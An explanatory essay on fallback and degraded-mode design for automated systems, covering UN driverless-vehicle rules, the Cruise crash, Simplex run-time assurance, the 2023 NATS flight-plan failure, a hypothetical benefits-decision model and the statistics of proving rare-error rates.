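The main international rules on the subject are new. A UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to enter into force in about a month. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the text a draft. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A companion text, Global Technical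 Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles before sale, and it does not automatically change their law.

In a session report included in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules generally rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements.

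The fallback rules specify when a vehicle must go to a mitigated risk condition, but not how it must get there or where it must end up, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a register of UN vehicle documents. A British paper of September 2026 in the same register discusses the triggers, which are fairly definite: a collision, a fault, a remote command that disables the system, an exit from the operating domain, or a failed handover to the person meant to take over. The rules leave the choice of stopping place largely to the manufacturer's design.

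Draft guidance had suggested that automated driving features without a person in the vehicle as a backup could meet a lower standard than features with one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting this, so that after leaving the operating domain both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way. China's new mandatory standard is more specific about the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the backup driver fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes on its way to a stop. A car with this ability can leave a fast lane before stopping.

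Stopping a car also takes time, and its brakes, steering and some of its sensors must keep working throughout, whatever else has failed. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of amendments to the global regulation, specifies a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table that also specifies fallback to a mitigated risk condition. At that rate, a car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop.

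### Unsafe stops and the way out of them

Because the regulation relies on monitoring in service, it matters which stops manufacturers have to report. They must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. According to *ADS* (2026), a proposal SAE submitted in April, the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre. SAE pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location.

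The experts finishing the official guidance did not close this gap. According to the GlobalAutoRegs record, in July they removed provisions about the chosen stopping place and left cases where that place contributes to a later collision for the next phase of work. But they added an example that helps a little, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A manufacturer might then have to report a stop in the lane if it had committed to stopping on the shoulder in its safety case, but would not if it had committed to less.

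SAE has a reasonable point about definitions, since a duty to report every "unsafe" stop would produce inconsistent data if each company decided what the word meant. But regulators could avoid that judgement by requiring companies to report the location of each stop, the speed limit there, whether the vehicle blocked a lane and how long it stayed. In a related request to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, asked for crash reports to state whether the system had initiated a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff were involved. It also asked for companies to report miles travelled so that readers can calculate rates from the counts.

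The time a vehicle spends stopped matters as much as the place. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites an earlier argument that how acceptable such stops are depends on how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves them. Total exposure is roughly the number of stops multiplied by the average minutes stopped and the risk per minute. If a company halves the number of stops but the average stop lasts three times as long, exposure rises by half.

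Most rules don't specify what should happen after an automated vehicle makes a fallback stop. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from flash ice and lost radio contact to passengers interfering with the vehicle, and looked for instructions on what should follow. The clearest they found was in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs fully automated vehicles. It allows a vehicle to leave a fallback stop only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is no longer present. This criterion suits temporary causes, such as a burst of heavy rain.

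The rule that a stopped car must stay put until the cause is resolved suits partial failures less well. If a car has lost its backup power supply but can still drive, the rule keeps it where it is, even in a traffic lane, though driving slowly to a car park might be safer. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for making that choice, or for removing a car whose fault persists. A remote operator has to decide, possibly while overseeing several vehicles with incomplete data about each. National rules differ on what the operator may do. In Germany the operator can suggest another manoeuvre to the vehicle, while in Switzerland only a driver on the spot can move a car that cannot leave by itself.

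### The Cruise crash

The October 2023 crash is a difficult case for the idea of a safe state because the robotaxi was already in one. It left that state and dragged the pedestrian because its software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over.

Exponent, whose analysis Cruise commissioned, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car stopped because a fault monitor built for a different purpose detected an imbalance among its wheels and shut the car down. Without that monitor, the car might have gone further. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

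Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would hardly ever reveal such an error, so Cruise would have had to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating a person underneath the car after every type of collision.

The new global regulation removes the need to distinguish frontal impacts from side impacts. The draft quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". Under this rule, the software would only have needed to detect that a collision had occurred, which it did. Like a reactor trip, the rule does not require a diagnosis to be safe.

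The carmakers' group objects that the rule assumes help will arrive soon, which it won't in many parts of the United States. A robotaxi that clips a mirror on a rural highway at night could sit in a traffic lane for half an hour, and a second crash might be worse than the first. Still, the rule looks right for low-speed city streets, where somebody may be under the car and emergency crews are near. On fast roads, a better version might let a remote operator release the car after using cameras to check around and under it, though many cars lack the equipment for this.

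Canada's delegation has proposed that Regulation No. 185 require a system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The change would give an inspector grounds to ask how the software makes that choice, which Cruise's software got wrong.

### What a degraded mode has to specify

Practice across these industries suggests that the description of a degraded mode should include the condition for entering it, the functions that remain, a time limit, the notice the operator receives, and the condition for returning to normal. The table compares an aircraft, an insulin pump and a stopped driverless car on each of these points.

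| | Airbus alternate law | MiniMed 670G "safe basal" | Driverless car after a fallback stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Certain failures, such as two of three air-data sources | Missing or unreliable sensor data | Collision, fault, exit from the operating domain or failed handover |
| Remaining functions | Manual flight with a load-factor limit | Fixed background dose | Standing still; contact with remote staff where provided |
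| Time limit | The rest of the flight at most | 90 minutes | None in the UN or EU rules described here |
| Notice to the operator | Amber marks and a message | Alert on the pump | Depends on the manufacturer's design |
| Return criterion | Depends on the failure; sometimes only after landing | Reliable sensor data again | EU: confirmation that the cause is gone |

The time limit is the easiest part of a degraded mode to leave out, because a mode that works tolerably well removes the pressure to repair anything. Airlines' minimum equipment lists let an aircraft fly with certain items broken but set a repair deadline for each, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days. If the item is still broken after the deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground. California's order against Waymo's freeway driving has no deadline, but it has less need of one because the restriction costs the company money every day.

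A notice to the operator is useful only if it states what has changed. A pilot needs to know that the aircraft can now stall, and "System degraded" would not convey that. The equivalent notice for a caseworker at the benefits agency would state that the model's refusals no longer count as decisions and that each one needs a full review.

### The safe state of a benefits model

Switching off the benefits agency's model would swamp the caseworkers, refusing every claim would leave eligible people without money, and granting every claim would pay people who do not qualify. The model therefore has no harmless state, which makes it more like the insulin pump than the reactor. The agency should ask how fast each error does harm and whether it can undo the damage. A household that misses a payment may fall behind on rent within weeks, and if it loses its home, an apology six months later will not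 restore it. An overpayment costs public money straight away, but the agency can stop it once it finds the mistake. Recovering the money can push a family into debt, so the agency would have to write off part of the overpayment or collect it slowly.

For people already on benefits, the agency can keep paying the last amount it confirmed, much as a pump returns to a programmed rate. This is a fairly good fallback. New claimants have no confirmed amount, so the agency could instead use the degraded mode in which caseworkers review every proposed refusal.

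That mode works only for a short time. Suppose the model proposes to refuse 10% of the 1,800 claims it handles each day, or 180. Caseworkers can handle only 50 of these a day, so the queue grows by 130 a day. After *n* days it holds 130*n* refusals, and a new one waits 130*n* / 50 = 2.6*n* working days. The wait exceeds ten working days by the end of the fourth day. If the agency thinks a household can manage a wait of at most ten working days, it can use this mode for only three days before it needs another fallback.

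The agency could then make an interim payment to everyone in the queue until a caseworker reaches their claim. At $100 a week each, paying the 2,600 people waiting after 20 working days would cost $260,000 a week, and many of them would not qualify. The agency could perhaps afford this for a month while it repaired the model or borrowed staff. Someone would have to approve the budget beforehand, because the agency is unlikely to get approval within three days during a failure.

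As in the Cruise crash, the right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. Reviewing refusals protects people from a model that refuses too often, but if the model has begun to grant claims wrongly, those errors get through because nobody checks the 1,620 claims a day that it grants. The agency would have to know which way the model was failing before it chose a mode, and a daily audit that finds about two errors might take weeks to show this. The agency could avoid having to find out first by making an interim payment on every claim the model handles, whether the model proposes to grant or refuse it. This would limit both the loss from wrong grants and the hardship from wrong refusals, but many eligible people would receive less than they are owed until a caseworker or a repaired model settled their claims.

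## Switching to a simpler backup

The benefits agency had to know how its model was failing before it could choose a fallback. **Run-time assurance**, a design engineers use when unverified software controls a machine, largely avoids this problem. A trusted monitor can take control from the untrusted component and give it to a trusted backup. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely test new controllers on dangerous machines.

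Simplex has three components. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, and today it is often a neural network. The baseline controller, or backup, is simple enough for engineers to verify. The decision module chooses which of the two is in control. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis from Sha's group, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

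The backup has to keep the machine safe, but it does not have to do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. If braking is enough to keep the machine safe, the backup only needs to be able to brake.

### The switching rule

A state is recoverable if the backup could take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. The decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge only while every state the machine could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

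To prove that this works, suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable, so it will still be in a recoverable state then, or the backup takes over while the current state is still recoverable. The machine therefore stays safe however badly the advanced controller behaves, and nobody has to work out why it is misbehaving.

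Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 40 metres. The decision module checks twice a second, and between checks the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car covers 10.25 metres before the next check and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than 54.35 metres away.

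A designer who forgot about the gap between checks might set the threshold at 40 metres. A car 41 metres from the obstacle would then pass the check, and half a second later it could be 30.75 metres away and travelling faster. Even if the backup then braked perfectly, the car would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h.

A threshold of 150 metres would prevent the collision, but in a city something stationary is nearly always within that distance, so the backup would be in control most of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that frequent unnecessary stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness, and recommends reporting false alarms and completed tasks alongside successful recoveries. Checking more often is a better way to avoid needless takeovers. With ten checks a second, the threshold in this example falls from about 54 metres to 43.

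Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, turn these concerns into two properties that software can try to prove automatically: that the module checks often enough, and that the system can recover within a set time. An audit method called *RISK* (2026) looks for late recoveries in industrial control systems. It classes a recovery as infeasible if it takes too long or if the plant breaches the limit that the recovery was supposed to protect, and as unsafe if the recovery itself breaches another limit, as might happen if relieving the pressure in one tank overfilled another.

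### Computing the recoverable states

A single formula gives the recoverable states for a braking car, but they are harder to calculate for most machines. One method, **reachability analysis**, calculates every state the machine could reach within a given time, allowing for all the actions and disturbances the designers consider possible. Exact answers are rarely practical for complicated systems, so engineers calculate a set that is somewhat too large. This is safe, but it makes the backup take over earlier than necessary.

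Another method, from Yang, Islam and colleagues' *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, avoids calculating every path by using a function called a **barrier certificate**. The function is positive in every unsafe state, and it cannot rise from zero or below to a positive value while the backup is in control. If it is zero or negative when the backup takes over, the machine can never reach an unsafe state.

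The braking car has a simple barrier certificate. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and

*B* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *d*,

the braking distance minus the distance available. A collision makes *d* negative and therefore *B* positive. Under full braking, the first term falls at a rate of *v*, and *d* falls at the same rate, so *B* does not change until the car stops. If *B* was −5 metres when the backup took over, the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

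For systems with many variables, researchers sometimes train a neural network to estimate which states are recoverable, but this estimate can be wrong. Conformal methods account for this by using the network's past errors to set a safety margin. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the switching threshold during operation, based on the errors in the system's past predictions. Conformal methods generally control how often errors occur, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that the machine never enters an unsafe state.

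A black-box variant of Simplex removes the need to verify the backup. At each step, an unverified backup proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, for example with every robot in a group standing still. The decision module checks the advanced controller's next action followed by that plan. If the whole sequence is safe, the module allows the action and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the plan stored at the previous step, which has already passed the check. In simulated case studies, this design provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks it used occasionally produced unsafe actions. Because the system checks plans as it runs instead of verifying the backup in advance, it needs more computing at every step.

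### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after an unrecoverable action until someone re-enabled it by hand. Automatic return is more useful, but it needs its own threshold. If the advanced controller regained control as soon as the takeover condition ended, a machine near the boundary could change controllers at every check. Designers prevent this with **hysteresis**, a return criterion stricter than the takeover condition.

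*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives switching distances for a small simulated rover. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. It must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and it has a sensor margin of 0.01 metres. These distances add up to 0.41 metres, so at top speed the backup takes over if the next action would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle. The neural network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover takes five steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the backup cannot be needed again for at least the next four steps.

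The takeover decision also has to be quick, while the decision to return can usually wait because the backup is in control. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, therefore base the takeover on immediate risk and the return on a slower search through possible future events, such as changes in weather or traffic. They penalise repeated switching only when deciding whether to return, since a penalty on takeovers could keep a dangerous controller in charge. In simulated driving, their method led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives they tested. However, their takeover test weighs speed against collision risk using a neural network's estimates, so it gives no guarantee unless a designer adds a verified rule.

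For systems with several backups, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that starts with the fastest verified backup able to recover the system from its present state, then switches to faster ones as they become safe to use. The backups form a finite, ordered list, so the switching must end. The advanced controller returns once the system is inside a defined safe region, so nobody has to guess how long to wait.

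### Tests on neural controllers

Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points among 12 fixed obstacles, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs. While the backup was in control, the system kept training the neural network, with a large penalty for any action that would have been unrecoverable. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points with no backup. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before the extra training to 8 after it, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

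The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable action by some networks with a safe one and trained those networks on the replacements. These networks produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad actions produced none. A backup that corrects a model's mistakes can therefore leave the model just as dependent on it if the model is trained only on the corrected output.

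Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network. The backup, which turns off the insulin pump, was needed in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. But the proof of safety covers only dangerously low blood glucose, because the designers did not count the effects of leaving the pump off for too long as unsafe states.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the idea on physical machines. They ran the neural network and the safety software on the same chip but in separate compartments, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's compartment would not stop the monitor. Their first machine was also an inverted pendulum. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the states from which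 the backup can certainly recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. The backup also takes over if the network's answer is late. The slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The pendulum's monitor checks the present state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They report that this never caused a problem. That may be acceptable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it means the proof no longer applies.

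Their second machine was a wheeled rover driving down a corridor. Near an obstacle, the safety software limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person confirmed it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover near the walls and it still completed the course. The paper describes individual runs without giving a failure rate, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

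### Calling a stronger model instead

A system at risk of failing could also hand over control to a more capable one. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) does this with robot policies, the models that turn a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. A small policy with 450 million parameters controls a simulated robot arm, while a small classifier uses the policy's internal activity to estimate the risk that the task will fail. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, a policy about nine times larger takes over for at least 30 steps. The small policy regains control after the risk has stayed below a lower threshold.

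The small policy alone failed 646 of 700 tasks. With AEGIS, which ran the larger policy for 38% of steps, the robot completed 10.1% of those 646. When Chen gave the larger policy a similar share of steps without using the warning signal, the robot completed 4.6% of the failed tasks, or 5.1% when the takeovers came at random, so the signal roughly doubled the number of rescues. But about 90% of the failures remained. In a pilot, the larger policy succeeded about 95% of the time when it ran throughout, so running it all the time is probably better where that is feasible.

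AEGIS has no set of states from which the larger policy is certain to recover, so it has no proof like the one for Simplex. A larger model is also harder to verify. Handing over to one can add expertise but does not guarantee safety, so it suits tasks where a failure wastes time but does not hurt anyone.

Chen also cites research on language models in which a predictor that was very good at spotting failures still reduced the success rate by 26 percentage points, because its interventions disrupted attempts that would have succeeded. AEGIS therefore blocks takeovers during the first fifth of each task. Simplex designers have to consider the same risk when they choose how early the backup should take over.

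### What the guarantee depends on

The Simplex guarantee holds only if the engineers' model of the machine is sound, the backup is trustworthy, and the monitor does not fail together with the component it watches.

The model of the machine includes assumptions, such as how well the brakes work. If the road in the earlier example is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the threshold of 54.35 metres is much too short. The car could hit the obstacle at up to 48 km/h, even though the decision module followed its rule exactly. The correct threshold would be about 84 metres. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can also make the model wrong by changing how the machine responds, and they propose a version of Simplex designed to cope with software and physical failures at once.

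A backup has to work in the conditions in which it takes over, which may be rare and hard to test. Whether it works can also depend on what the system was doing beforehand. In an example from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a drone lands when its vision software becomes unreliable. Even a perfect landing routine would not help if the drone were over trees or a busy road. The proposed controller therefore makes small changes to the drone's normal flight so that a safe landing area is always within reach.

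The monitor can fail along with the component it watches if they share a sensor. Nesti and colleagues' corridor rover uses the same laser scanner for its neural network and its monitor, so neither can detect an obstacle the scanner misses. They suggest adding a separate check for sensor faults. Shared computing time is another weakness. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (2017) describe how untrusted software that runs too long can delay other programs and leave the monitor with no output to check, while the vehicle's momentum carries it into danger.

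These are examples of **common-cause failure**, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup. Suppose a program fails on one input in 100,000. If a backup fails equally often but independently, both fail together on one input in 10 billion. If the backup is an identical copy, both fail on one in 100,000, and the copy adds no protection against bad inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces these shared faults. It may not eliminate them, since different AI models can also make the same mistakes.

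### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, one flight plan disabled the system that processes flight plans automatically for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. The plan was valid and described a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the sequence:

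1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the point where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. A European system had added them later.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
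4. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down so that the data would not reach air traffic controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut itself down too.

All this took about 20 seconds. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds. It would have protected NATS against a broken computer or a power cut, but it applied the same logic to the same flight plan.

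NATS found that the design included logic to handle this case, but that the manufacturer had accidentally left it out of the code. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing a delay. That record was good evidence that failures were rare, but not that the backup would help when one occurred.

The remaining fallback was for staff to enter flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so NATS had to restrict the number of flights. The automatic system was down for six hours, partly because its log did not show which plan had caused the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The review found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, so the shutdown worked as a fail-safe, but NATS lacked a fail-operational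 mode that could keep most flights moving.

A simpler backup could have set the one unreadable plan aside, alerted staff and processed the rest. NATS maintains that the software could not reject the plan without a clear understanding of the problem. That is a reasonable objection to deleting a plan, because controllers need to know about every aircraft, but a less convincing one to holding it for a person to enter. Staff already corrected the few plans that the system rejected on ordinary days.

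### A backup for the benefits model

Part of the benefits agency's problem fits the Simplex rule well. Suppose the agency wants every household to get a decision or an interim payment within ten working days, and a payment takes two working days to arrive. If staff check the queue every day, they must order a payment for anyone who has waited more than seven days, because the next check would be too late. If they check only every five working days, they must pay everyone who has waited more than three days, including many who were about to get a decision. As with the car, the backup must act earlier when checks are less frequent.

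Replacing the model's decisions is harder. The agency could use fixed rules to grant the clearest claims, such as those with no missing documents and official records showing an income well below the limit. Staff can read the rules and test them on past claims. But if the rules settled 60% of the 2,000 daily claims, 800 would be left for caseworkers who can handle 250, and the queue would grow by 550 a day. To keep the queue from growing, the rules would have to settle 87.5% of claims, and rules that broad would probably make many of the errors the agency bought a model to avoid.

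An older version of the model could handle the full volume, and switching to it works well when a recent update caused the trouble, because the switch removes that update. It is a poor backup if the claims have changed, since it learned from even older ones. Caseworkers can notice unusual circumstances and phone a claimant to check a doubtful figure, but they can handle only an eighth of the claims, much as NATS's staff could handle only about a twelfth of the flight plans.

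| Backup | Can the agency predict the effect of switching? | Is the backup trustworthy? | Could it fail with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, after testing them on recent claims | Yes, for clear cases | Yes, if income records are wrong |
| Older model | Only if claims have not changed much | It has a record, but on older claims | Very likely, through shared data and similar training |
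| Caseworkers | Yes: the queue grows by 1,750 a day | Mostly, for up to 250 claims a day | Less likely, though they use the same files |

The most practical backup probably uses fixed rules to grant clear cases, caseworkers to decide the most urgent of the others, and interim payments to support everyone still waiting. All three could still fail if a corrupted feed of income records made people look richer or poorer than they were. The agency could guard against this by comparing a sample of records with payslips or bank statements that the model never uses.

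The agency would also have to know when to switch. A rover's monitor can measure the distance to a wall directly, but the audit team has to decide a claim again to find out whether the model got it wrong. Because the team checks so few claims, the switch to even an excellent backup might come weeks late.

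## Why statistical errors escape fault detection

The benefits agency learns of its model's mistakes late because a wrong decision doesn't break anything. The servers run, the claim files load, and the decision comes out in the usual format. Engineers design most fault detection to find broken parts, so every diagnostic test can pass on a day when the model gets 36 claims wrong.

### Random and systematic failures

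A **random hardware failure** happens at an unpredictable time, when a part wears out or is damaged. The failure rate is more predictable, because a manufacturer that runs thousands of identical relays learns roughly how many will fail per million hours. A self-test can often find the broken part. For example, a computer can write a pattern into its memory and read it back, and any mismatch reveals a damaged cell.

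A **systematic failure** comes from a mistake in the design, the software or the instructions for use. Every copy has the mistake from the first day, so replacing a part with a new copy doesn't help. The same input under the same conditions produces the same failure each time.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, explain why software can still look as if it fails at random. The mistakes are fixed, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a mistake, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

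1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one claim in 100,000 triggers a grave mistake. At 1,800 claims a day, the agency has a 1.8% chance of making at least one on any given day and a more than 99% chance over a year.

A learned model's errors are systematic failures that are unusually hard to see. Suppose the agency's model misjudges self-employed people whose income varies from month to month. It will tend to refuse their claims on every server, and each wrong refusal will look like a correct one. Some models, including most language models, choose their output partly by chance, so they might approve a claim on one run and refuse it on the next. But the risk of error still depends on the claim, and hardware self-tests won't reveal it.

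The right answer may also come too late to serve as a check, or not at all. A tumour that a screening model misses may be found a year later, when the patient has symptoms. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The benefits agency may hear of a wrong refusal if the claimant appeals, but people whose claims it wrongly grants have little reason to report the error.

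### What is new about learned models

Ordinary software also fails systematically, as the UK's flight-planning system did in 2023. The difference from learned models is that NATS could check that system's code against its design. Butler and Finelli describe software as correct or incorrect "with respect to its specification", and the flight-planning system had one.

Nobody has a full specification for a learned model, because developers train models on examples when they cannot write down the rule. They can state that a car must not enter a closed lane, but they cannot list every arrangement of cones, signs, lights and vehicles that closes one. Testers therefore have no complete specification to check the model against and must compare its outputs with people's judgements, one case at a time.

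A specification would miss, for example, the police manoeuvre that a Waymo car tried to pass on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was confused on first meeting one but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, which a list of signs, lane markings and speed limits would not have told a driver to do.

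Developers also accept that a learned model will make some errors. A company would send back a payroll program that miscalculated 2% of salaries, but a claims model that is wrong 2% of the time may be performing as its supplier promised. One wrongly refused claim therefore does not show that the model needs fixing.

Repairs to a model are also harder to trust than repairs to conventional code. An engineer who adds a missing line can often argue that the rest of the program will behave as before, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on many inputs, including ones it used to handle correctly.

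These differences are a matter of degree, since the specifications of large conventional programs have gaps and learned models can have partial specifications. For instance, a benefit payment cannot be negative, and two claims that differ only in the claimant's name should get the same decision. The agency can check rules like these automatically, which takes little effort and is worth doing. But these checks catch absurd outputs, so they can miss the wrongful refusal of an eligible person, which usually looks reasonable.

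### How long it takes to rule out a rare error

Without a full specification, the agency has to rely heavily on testing. Suppose it wants to show that the model makes grave errors, such as cutting off someone who needs the payment for medical care, in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the probability of finding no grave errors in *n* randomly chosen cases would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 cases. The agency therefore needs about 300,000 checked cases without a grave error to be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

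At 100 cases a day, this would take the audit team more than eight years without a day off. If the team found a single grave error along the way, it would need about 474,000 cases in total, which would take 13 years. The same calculation gives the time needed for other limits:

| Limit on the error rate | Checked cases needed, with no errors | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
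| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 82 years |

Testing can establish modest levels of reliability quite quickly. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Ashmore accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case.

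Testing a system to confirm that it meets the strictest reliability targets is impractical. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a while without failing should give it even odds of running for that long again. A year of audits would cover 36,500 of the agency's claims, which is as many as the model decides in 20 days. If those audits found no grave error, they would justify only even odds that the model will make none in the next 20 days. An observer with strong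 prior reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but the paper found that a good development process and a record of similar products usually add only a little confidence.

The agency could try to speed up testing by running the model on 300,000 old claims in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli agree that fast testing can work for systems that receive inputs slowly, but note that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. If that takes half an hour per claim, 300,000 claims would occupy 75 people for a year. The agency could instead compare the model's answers with the decisions caseworkers made at the time. But if caseworkers got 1% of those claims wrong, the agency would be looking for about three grave errors by the model in a comparison that also contained about 3,000 human errors.

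Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary considerably between users, and that engineers cannot yet use results from one setting to predict reliability in another. Over eight years, the agency would probably change its model and legislators would change the benefits, and each change would weaken the evidence collected before it.

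Correcting errors as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns, because frequent errors tend to show up early and rare ones later. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That less than fourfold improvement took nearly 12 times as much total running time. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

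### Why a vote between models may not help

If one model cannot be shown to be reliable enough, the agency could use three and take the majority decision, much as a reactor's protection system compares four channels. If each of three channels fails with probability *p* and they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three channels each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote fails in about 0.03% of cases, so voting cuts failures by a factor of more than 30. If the three channels always fail on the same cases, the vote fails 1% of the time and the extra two channels add nothing. If every failure affects exactly two of the three, the vote fails in 1.5% of cases, which is worse than using one channel.

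Even a small overlap in the channels' failures removes much of the benefit of voting. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all three, and the rest are independent. The shared cause alone causes the vote to fail in 0.1% of cases. The total failure rate is about 0.12%, four times the rate with fully independent channels.

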